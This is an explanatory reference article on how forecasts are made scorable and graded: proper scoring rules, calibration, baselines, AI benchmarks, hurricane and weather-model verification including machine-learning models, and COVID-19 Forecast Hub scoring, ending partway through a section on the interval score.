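# Track records of AI forecasts: how predictions are scored, resolved and retired

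## What makes a forecast scorable?

Researchers, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, forecasting platforms and private individuals publish forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when, and of how these systems will change work and the economy. A forecaster's track record lists their forecasts alongside what later happened, and people use it to decide how far to trust the next one. The record is useful for this only if each forecast could have turned out wrong in a way that both the forecaster and a critic would have to accept.

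Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. One reason was that forecasters who knew the scoring system could raise their scores by forecasting something other than what they expected. AI forecasters have had a more basic problem with choosing what to forecast. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues judged that most attempts to forecast AI had not been very effective, perhaps because the forecasters had picked targets like "machine intelligence", for which nobody had a measure. As a counterexample, they cite a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake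 the best human player in 1997. Chess ratings existed independently of Russell and Norvig, so nobody had to argue about whether the forecast had come true.

### From a claim to a question

The claim "AI will soon write most code" cannot be scored as it stands, because "soon" sets no deadline and "most code" doesn't specify whose code counts. In any given year, some company will report a high share and another a low one. To make the claim scorable, the forecaster has to turn it into a forecast question, which is a question about the future with a stated deadline and rules for deciding the answer. These rules are called resolution criteria, and resolving a question means declaring its answer under them.

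The claim doesn't specify an event. One candidate is that the median professional developer in a large survey reports that AI tools generated more than half of the code they added to a project in the past month. This wording excludes suggestions the developer discarded and evidence from a single AI company, and it defines "most" as more than half. Even ordinary words can make a forecast hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. The price was exact, but near the end of 2021 the parties still needed an arbiter because they had not agreed on what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

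The forecast also needs a deadline, here the last edition of the survey published by December 31, 2027. Without one, the forecaster could answer every disappointment with "not yet". Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people submit probabilities, requires absolute dates in its *Question Approval Checklist* because a phrase like "after this question opened" may be hard to interpret ten years later.

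The third addition is a probability, such as 70%. Without one, the forecaster can write "likely" and later claim to have meant 55% or 95%, whichever looks better. Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst, wanted his colleagues to replace such words with numbers. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, inertia and bad incentives kept the vague words in use, though the intelligence community eventually took his advice.

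Last, the question must name a resolution source, specifying which survey will be used, who runs it, and which figure in it counts. Naming the source beforehand prevents people from searching after the deadline for a study that gives the answer they want. However, the named source may fail to confirm something that happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Forecasters who had confidently and correctly predicted a launch therefore scored badly. Metaculus therefore has question writers decide whether forecasters should predict what the source will report or what will actually happen, and has them list fallback sources if they choose the latter.

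With all four additions, the forecast reads: "There is a 70% chance that the last edition of survey S published by December 31, 2027 will report a median above 50% for the share of developers' code that AI tools generated in the past month." If survey S no longer exists, whoever runs the question resolves it using a second named survey. If neither survey is published, they annul the question, declaring that it has no valid answer and scoring nobody.

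A good way to check a forecast question is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe, following the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among their examples of questions that do not clearly pass, since nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has the same defect, and *Best practices for question writing* gives it as an example of an ambiguous term.

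The developer survey passes the test, but it measures what developers report, and they may misjudge how much of their code came from a machine. It also leaves out people who write code without being developers. A forecaster could therefore get the question wrong and still be right about the claim. Metaculus handles large, vague claims by asking several narrow questions around them. This helps, but readers still have to decide how much they can infer about the large claim from the narrow answers.

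### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original formula added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Metaculus has pointed out that one who picks probabilities at random does worse, scoring 0.33 on average.

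The squaring looks arbitrary, and it is what makes the rule work. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and considers stating some number p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which multiplies out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not contain p, so the forecast does not affect it. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Forecasters therefore get the lowest expected score by stating exactly what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier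 as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying either 90% or 50% raises it to 0.25.

If the penalty is the gap between p and y without squaring, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about a "linear score" for forecasts of quantities, which has intuitive appeal but is not proper. Another method is to count how often the likelier outcome came true. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this as proper but not strictly proper, because it considers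 only which side of 50% a forecast falls on. Forecasters don't worsen their expected score by being honest, but they get the same score for saying 51% as for saying 99%.

The argument depends on the forecaster wanting a good expected score. One who wants to win a contest or make headlines may well do better by forecasting 99%.

The other common rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. Higher is better here, and the best possible score is 0. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), whose slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

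Here is the developer-survey forecast under both rules, with three other probabilities that the forecaster might have stated (natural logarithms):

| Stated probability | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Log, if Yes | Log, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

If the survey comes in below 50%, a forecast of 99% receives twice the Brier penalty of a forecast of 70%, and nearly four times the log penalty. A forecast of 100% receives an infinite log penalty, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however well later forecasts do. Metaculus uses log scores because they are sensitive at the extremes, and it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

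The log score and the Brier score can disagree about which forecaster did better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, while another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better log score (−0.60 against −0.69) because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score, in the version that counts all three outcomes, because the second put all their remaining probability on a single wrong outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so people comparing forecasters have to choose a rule that suits their purpose. They should choose it before the outcomes are known, because otherwise forecasters could pick whichever rule favors them.

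### Scoring a number or a date

Many AI forecasts take the form of a date. For these the usual rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

In the CRPS formula, F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to the answer being x or less, y is the answer, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when the answer is x or less and 0 otherwise. A forecast of a date implies a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline ("will it have happened by then?"), and the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores of these forecasts.

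Suppose a forecaster is asked in which year the developer survey will first report a majority, and gives a 10% chance that it happens by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2030. It happens in 2029. The right answers for the four deadlines were No, No, Yes and Yes, so the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0. Counting in whole years, the CRPS is their sum, 0.21 years. A forecaster who gave only "2028" would score 1 year, and one who gave only "2027" would score 2. The CRPS of a forecast without any spread is the size of its error, so, as Gneiting and Raftery observe, single-number and probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly.

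The CRPS also gives credit for probability placed close to the correct answer, whereas the log score for a continuous quantity depends only on the probability density at the exact answer. When forecasters submit only a median and a few intervals, as epidemic modellers often do, the weighted interval score approximates the CRPS.

A forecast of when an event will happen that covers dates up to 2040 has no final continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) until the event occurs. But if it gives the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates, we can compute a Brier score as each date passes, and so partly check the forecast early. We can't do this with a forecast worded only as "probably in the 2030s", because it doesn't attach a probability to any specific date.

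### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked this for a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed about 7% of the forecasts that put its chance below 20%, which is consistent with good calibration, but only half of those that put it at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the high forecasts overstated its chance and would have needed correcting before use.

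But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. If it rains on three days in ten, a person who says "30%" every morning without looking out of the window is calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated such a person, whom they call the climatological forecaster. The simulation drew a "state of the atmosphere" 10,000 times, each time with an outcome scattered around it. An ideal forecaster saw the state and centred a forecast on it. The climatological forecaster ignored the state and always gave the same long-run distribution, with twice the variance of the ideal forecast. The two looked the same on the standard calibration chart, as did two other forecasters that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

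The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts themselves. Gneiting and colleagues advise making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows. Proper scores reward both properties, as the formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q) shows when q is the frequency with which events given probability p actually happen. The first term is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is largest when q is 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%. The forecaster who says 30% every day receives an average penalty of 0.21. Another who is equally well calibrated, but can sort the same days into equal halves with a 10% and a 50% chance of rain, receives an average penalty of 0.17.

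A handful of questions is too few to judge a forecaster by calibration or score. If two forecasters answer questions whose true probability is always 70%, and one says 70% while the other says 60%, the first has the better expected Brier score by 0.01. But the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about nine times that, so the expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Few forecasters of AI have answered nearly that many, and questions about AI are seldom independent, because one breakthrough or slowdown can settle many of them together.

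### Baselines and the base-rate problem

We can judge a Brier score of 0.19 only against a baseline, a simple forecast that a serious forecaster ought to beat. For weather, the baseline is usually the long-run frequency for the place and season. For AI, it might be "no change" or a straight continuation of the recent trend.

The skill score expresses the comparison as a fraction: the improvement over the baseline's score, as a share of the baseline's score. With Brier scores this comes to

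skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, a forecaster no better than the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. In an example from Brier's paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. If the chance of rain based on past records had been 20%, forecasting 20% each time would have scored 0.44, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.44, or 0.57. Forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42, which lowers the skill score to 0.55. The 20% baseline is fairer because a person could have looked it up beforehand, while nobody could have known in advance that 30% was the right number.

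Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by reporting probabilities that differ from their actual beliefs. For the Brier skill score, they cite Allan Murphy's 1973 result that this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so short records call for extra caution.

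Baselines matter most when comparing two records built on different questions. Suppose a forecaster knows only how often events in a set happen, and gives that base rate, b, as the probability of every event. The average Brier score is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b², which simplifies to b(1 − b). If half of the events happen, the score is 0.25. If a tenth of them happen, the score improves to 0.09 only because the events are rarer.

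Suppose Anna scores 0.20 on a set where half the events happened, and Ben scores 0.12 on a set where a tenth did. Ben's raw score is much better, but Anna beat her base rate, with a skill of 0.20, while Ben would have done better to forecast 10% every time. His skill is −0.33. Measured against a baseline of always forecasting 50%, Ben's skill becomes 0.52, which he can truthfully advertise. A record has to state its baseline because the choice can change a forecaster's skill from negative to positive.

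Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Skill scores do not fully solve this problem, because two sets with the same base rate can differ in how predictable they are. Some forecasting platforms publish difficulty-adjusted scores to correct for this. A forecast is also usually easier to make the day before the answer arrives than a year earlier. Metaculus averages scores over time, so a prediction that stands for two months counts twice as much as one that stands for one month. The same forecasts will look better in a record that scores only the final prediction than in one that averages.

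### Two common yardsticks for AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what AI systems can do, usually by the share of tasks a system completes. Benchmarks suit forecast questions because they produce published numerical scores. But a score depends on the version of the task set, the number of attempts testers allow, and the software around the AI system, so the resolution criteria have to specify all three. The score also measures something narrower than what most people want to know. For example, a system that solves 90% of a set of programming puzzles may still be little help with a company's old, badly documented code.

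METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure intended to be closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the system's chance of success, which tends to fall as the human time rises. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at that rate means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean the system runs for two hours or could replace an employee for that long. The horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate, and a different collection of tasks would give a different figure, so a forecast has to specify both the success rate and the tasks. Some tasks must also be hard enough that the system often fails, or the crossing point is an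 extrapolation.

### Six criteria for a forecasting record

This reference applies six tests to every public forecasting record. They are its own record criteria and not an established standard.

1. The wording carries a date and sits in an archive, so that a reader can see what the forecaster originally wrote and when any change came. Metaculus, for instance, discourages changes to a question after it opens and typically notes them in the question's text.

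2. The forecast gives a probability, or an interval with a stated chance of containing the answer. "Could", "likely" and "on track for" do not count.

3. The forecaster, or whoever wrote the question, named the resolution source in advance.

4. The record lists every forecast, including misses and withdrawals. Omissions do a lot of work: a forecaster who gives 80% to ten events, of which six happen, has a Brier score of 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. If three of the four misses drop off the list, the score becomes 0.13.

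5. The record sets its scores against a baseline on the same questions, and the baseline is one that somebody could have stated beforehand.

6. Outsiders did the grading, or can repeat it from the published forecasts, outcomes and scoring formula.

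## How do weather services score and replace their models?

In 1884 John Finley, a lieutenant in the US Army Signal Corps, started issuing routine tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. He made 2,803 of them, of which only 100 called for a tornado, and he claimed that between 95.6 and 98.6% were accurate, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. They turned out as follows:

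| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 occasions, or 96.6% of the time. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, without ever warning anyone. Days without tornadoes are so common that the percentage mostly reflects correct forecasts for those days.

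*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that replies began to appear within six months. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert left out the correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the hits by the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. He also proposed a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. A hundred warnings scattered at random would have hit about two tornadoes, so the correction only lowers the score to 0.22. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had forecast one: 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. Forecasting "no tornado" every time scores zero on all three measures.

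Finley's forecasts did contain information, since tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his other forecasts. How skillful they appear depends on the measure. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian research center, adds a Heidke skill score of 36%, which compares the percentage correct with what random forecasts would achieve.

Issuing more warnings can also raise one measure and lower another. Suppose Finley had issued 200 more warnings and caught ten more tornadoes. Peirce's score would rise from 0.52 to 0.65, because 190 extra false alarms are a small share of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, while Gilbert's ratio would fall from 0.23 to 0.12. Whether the extra warnings would have been worth issuing depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado, which neither formula takes into account.

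### Grading a hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the National Weather Service, grades its own forecasts every year. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and the latest results.

Every six hours during a tropical cyclone, National Hurricane Center forecasters predict the position of its center and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. If something unexpected happens and they issue a special advisory before the next regular one, the original forecast still counts, so a quick correction can't remove a bad forecast from the record.

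After the season, the forecasters compare these numbers with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength that analysts make after it ends. The track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and reconstructed wind speeds. A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast.

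The National Hurricane Center (NHC) grades its forecasts against its own best track, a reconstruction that involves judgment because analysts smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path. This is less worrying because NHC (2026) publishes the errors of its individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can recompute the averages. The UK's Met Office also grades its own model against storm positions that NHC and other centers issue in real time. Its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* reports that using best tracks instead usually makes only minor differences to a season's average errors.

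As its baseline, NHC uses CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that predicts a storm's path from the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, without using data on the present state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (99 km) and CLIPER5 by 190.6 (353 km), which gives the official forecasts a skill of 72%. To keep the comparison fair, NHC runs CLIPER5 on the storm data that forecasters had at the time, because the cleaned-up best-track data would give it substantially lower errors.

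Some critics have argued that such baselines are poor measures of forecast difficulty, and that NHC should compare its forecasters with an average of several models. Cangialosi and colleagues respond by citing an unpublished NHC study covering 1990 to 2009. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours, which makes it a much weaker guide to difficulty at five days than at one. They conclude that the baseline is suitable, if imperfect, for a whole season and less useful for a single storm.

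The intensity results for 2025 show why NHC needs a baseline. The average 48-hour wind error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, 37% above the average of the previous five years, but the storms were also harder to predict. The error of the intensity baseline, a counterpart of CLIPER5 called Decay-SHIFOR5, rose by 40%, so the official forecasts' skill increased slightly, from 39% to 41%. About a tenth of the forecasts involved rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. NHC scores forecasts of these episodes with Gilbert's ratio from 1884, now called the critical success index.

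NHC's published probabilities are also checked for calibration. In 2025 forecasters issued 664 probabilities that a patch of disturbed weather in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. The 48-hour probabilities were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed more often than the lower seven-day probabilities indicated.

NHC also uses these errors to set the size of the "cone" on the following year's storm maps. It draws the cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of its official track errors over the previous five years. After the 2025 season, the 48-hour circle for the Atlantic shrank by 8%, to a radius of 62 nautical miles.

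### Machine-learning models under the same scores

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, which it calls a homogeneous comparison. If one model produced no forecasts for the year's three most erratic storms, NHC excludes those storms for every model. To be included, a model must have been available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every range. The main US global model, the GFS, finishes its noon run about an hour after NHC has issued the forecast based on noon data. NHC therefore scores the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength, because that is what forecasters could have used.

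The procedure takes no account of how a model works, so machine-learning models could enter on the same terms as the rest. Google DeepMind introduced a hurricane model in June 2025 and trained it on historical global weather and 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Most of its competitors instead solve physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere. These were the average errors in the Atlantic in 2025:

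| Forecast | Track, 48 h (nautical miles) | Track, 72 h | Track, 120 h | Wind, 48 h (knots) | Wind, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| No-skill baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 22.9 | 37.3 |
| Google DeepMind (ensemble mean) | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| HCCA (weighted mix of models) | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| European global model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 35.3 |
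| GFS | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| HAFS-A | 71.9 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| HWRF | 79.5 | 134.8 | 311.1 | 18.8 | 25.9 |
| HMON | 76.8 | 123.6 | 247.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

The official 48-hour track error is 49.2 here and 53.4 above because this comparison leaves out the season's first two storms, for which the DeepMind model was not yet available.

DeepMind's track error was 16% smaller than that of the official NHC forecast at 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72 hours, but the official forecast was more accurate at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as only "slightly" better at short range, which fits the 48-hour skill scores (78% against 74%) better than it fits the track errors. In the eastern Pacific, the model's biggest advantage was at long range, with a 120-hour error of 87 nautical miles against 112 for the official forecast.

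The results were closer for intensity. In the Atlantic, the DeepMind model roughly matched the official forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, it was the best individual model up to 48 hours, but the physics-based hurricane models beat it beyond that. These final figures are less favorable than the preliminary analysis by the retired NHC forecaster James Franklin, from which Local 10 reported in early November that the DeepMind model was the top model for both track and intensity in both oceans.

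These results cover only one season, and the 120-hour column rests on 59 forecasts. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors. The official forecast isn't fully independent of the AI models, because NHC first used such models in its real-time work in 2025. But these limits are unlikely to explain a lead in track forecasts over every physics-based model, in two oceans and at most ranges. The table also shows that a model's rank depends on what it is forecasting. The European model was among the best individual models for five-day tracks, but its 48-hour wind forecasts were worse than the no-skill baseline.

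The National Weather Service now has its own machine-learning models. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* describes a global model (AIGFS), an ensemble version (AIGEFS), and a hybrid that combines machine learning with the traditional approach.

### Scores that span decades

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs the European model in the table, presents its long-run progress in days. Its two main headline scores measure how many days ahead the forecasts stay above a fixed level of quality.

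One ECMWF score measures how well forecasts predict the large-scale flow of the atmosphere over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. ECMWF takes the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, and subtracts the normal value for the season from both the forecast and the later analysis of what happened. It then correlates the two resulting maps. Without the subtraction, forecasts would get credit for predicting normal differences between places, such as the Arctic being colder than Spain. The headline figure is the lead time at which the correlation drops to 80%.

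The other headline score is for the ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. It is the lead time at which the ensemble's skill relative to climatology falls to 25%, measured with the continuous ranked probability score for temperature about 1.5 km up. ECMWF averages the score over twelve months to remove seasonal variation. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimated that weather forecasts had long been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

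Improving scores could just mean that the weather had become easier to predict. To check, ECMWF also scores forecasts from a frozen system run over many years of weather. If the frozen system does better in some year, the weather was easier to predict that year. Only a gain over the frozen system counts as evidence of a better model. CLIPER5 is a similar baseline for hurricanes, though a frozen weather model is much harder to beat.

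### Tests on old storms and new ones

A weather service can test a replacement model in two ways before it switches. In a retrospective test, developers run the new model on past cases, using only the observations available at the time to start it, and compare its errors with those of the old model. This quickly yields several seasons of results, but the developers know how those cases turned out and may have adjusted the model until it handled them well. In a parallel run, both models forecast the same coming weather while the service still bases its official products on the old one. Developers can't tune the new model to weather that hasn't happened yet, but the service has to wait for enough cases.

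In 2017 the US National Weather Service replaced a hurricane model known as GFDL, after the laboratory that built it, with one called HMON. Developers had tested HMON retrospectively on the 2014–2016 seasons, and it consistently forecast track and intensity better than GFDL in both oceans. The National Hurricane Center evaluated and endorsed the results. The service said it also made the change because it wanted its models to share one software framework and because key staff who maintained GFDL had retired.

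The next generation, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), became operational on June 27, 2023, according to HFIP's *HAFS Enters Operations*. It was meant to succeed both HMON and an older model, HWRF, but both were still producing forecasts in 2025 and so appear in the table above. Keeping them made sense for forecasters. For Atlantic intensity, HAFS generally beat the older models in 2025, but HWRF and HMON were the best individual models at most ranges over 2023–2025 as a whole. In the eastern Pacific, HAFS led at most ranges over the same three years. The three-year figures also mix versions of HAFS, since the National Weather Service scheduled a new version for July 24, 2025 (*Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) to version 2.1*, 2025).

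### The end of the NAM

NOAA has shut down the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), which had run since 2005 and forecast regional weather up to 84 hours ahead. Its faults were well known. According to WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (2026), it often gave hurricanes a central pressure far below the real one, which implied a much stronger storm. Forecasters kept using it because it filled gaps left by larger models, particularly in winter weather. One Florida meteorologist told WLRN that she had used it daily throughout her career even though it exaggerated rainfall and cloud cover. A biased model may still be worth running because people who know its bias can correct for it.

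The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* invited objections until July 26, 2025. At the time, the service expected the replacement, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), in early 2026. Formal notices in 2026 set NAM's shutdown for August 31, with a public test feed of RRFS from about June 9. That would have given users about twelve weeks to compare the two models and adapt their software.

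The start of the feed was then delayed to July 7, but the shutdown date did not change, which cut the time between them from twelve weeks to eight. During a webinar, a user asked whether the switch would move if the feed was delayed again, and the National Weather Service replied that it had adjusted the schedule after such feedback. The service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System* (2026), a notice dated August 24, lists the feed as starting around August 11 and the switch as October 6, when the new system would start and the old ones would stop. If significant weather was occurring or expected that day, the service would wait for the next quiet weekday.

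The switch came on November 3, 2026, and NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, announced it two days later. NSF Unidata's *Rapid Refresh Forecast System and RRFS Ensemble Forecast System Output Availability* lists the NAM as decommissioned, along with three related systems, SREF, HREF and HiresW. The part of HiresW that covers Guam remains in use. The NAM's shutdown also ended NAM MOS, the statistical corrections that turned the model's output into local forecasts. Pilots in most of the country lost the coded wind and temperature tables they used to plan flights because, as AVweb's *NWS Discontinues Traditional Winds Aloft Forecast Tables* explains, the NAM supplied the data. These notices do not include HWRF or HMON among the retired systems.

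The August notice includes dates, file locations and a rule for bad weather, but no score that the RRFS had to reach before the NAM could be retired. NOAA calls the new forecasts more accurate and presents the change as modernization that replaces a patchwork of systems with one. Its announcement isn't always reliable on details. It gives the RRFS a range of seven days over the contiguous United States, while the August notice and Unidata's description of the data both give 84 hours. The NAM is therefore good evidence that a weather service can retire a model publicly and in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that poor scores caused the retirement, since the service had tolerated the errors for two decades.

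### What the weather services have to work with

A new model can build up a useful record in a season because outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. NHC issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, each with up to eight lead times, and most of the outcomes were known within five days. Some events are still scarce, such as rapid intensification. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of it in 2025, and NHC pools three seasons when it compares models on them.

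Google, ECMWF and NHC also measure their hurricane forecasts against the same best track, a reconstruction of the path the storm took. Without a shared best track, each developer could report errors against a reconstruction that suited its own model, and the table above would be impossible to compile.

Finally, a public body owns the record and has to keep it even when the results are awkward. Under a 1993 US law on government performance, NHC has official targets for its average 48-hour errors in the Atlantic. In 2025 the targets were 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for intensity. NHC missed both, with errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots, and published the misses in its own report. A public body can also run an old model beside its successor for several seasons, which a developer with a product to sell has little reason to do.

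## How were epidemic forecasts scored, and which were dropped?

Epidemic forecasters, like weather services, learn within weeks whether they were right. But their job is harder because people who read that a wave of infections is coming may stay at home and make it smaller, and because health departments keep revising the counts that forecasters are trying to predict.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. More than 90 groups from universities, companies and elsewhere submitted forecasts, and CDC used the Hub's combined forecast in its official communications about the pandemic.

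### A common format

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for forecasts of deaths. Every week, teams forecast how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks, and a few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for each of these numbers. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding, so a 90% quantile of 200 means the team sees a 90% chance of 200 deaths or fewer. The range between the 10% and 90% quantiles is an 80% interval.

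Teams with several models had to choose in advance which one would count. The Hub told teams it would score death forecasts against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. It also set a weekly deadline, but about 6% of the submissions in the evaluation were made or changed more than a day after it. In each case, the team stated in the public archive that it was fixing a coding error and had used no later data.

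The Hub added two forecasts of its own. Its baseline uses last week's count as the median for every coming week and bases the width of its intervals on the size of past weekly changes. Its ensemble combines all the complete forecasts that teams submit each week.

This arrangement meets all six record criteria, although the graders had ties to the teams. Many of the study's authors had submitted models, and a model from UMass Amherst itself ranked second, behind the ensemble. But the forecasts, outcomes and scoring code are public, so anyone can recompute the ranking.

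### The weighted interval score

CDC's earlier influenza contests asked forecasters to give a probability for each preset range and scored them with versions of the log score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains why this was impractical for COVID-19. Outcomes varied too much between places and weeks for one sensible set of ranges, and quantiles alone don't give the probability of an outcome beyond the outermost quantile. Even a perfectly calibrated team would see about one such outcome a week across more than 50 states and territories. The influenza contests had also cut the log score off at −10 and, until 2018–19, given credit for near misses, and both changes made the score improper.

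The Hub's score starts from a single interval. Suppose a team gives an 80% interval of 100 to 200 deaths. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the probability the forecast puts outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. The team scores 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 if the state reports 260 deaths, and 100 if it reports 180.

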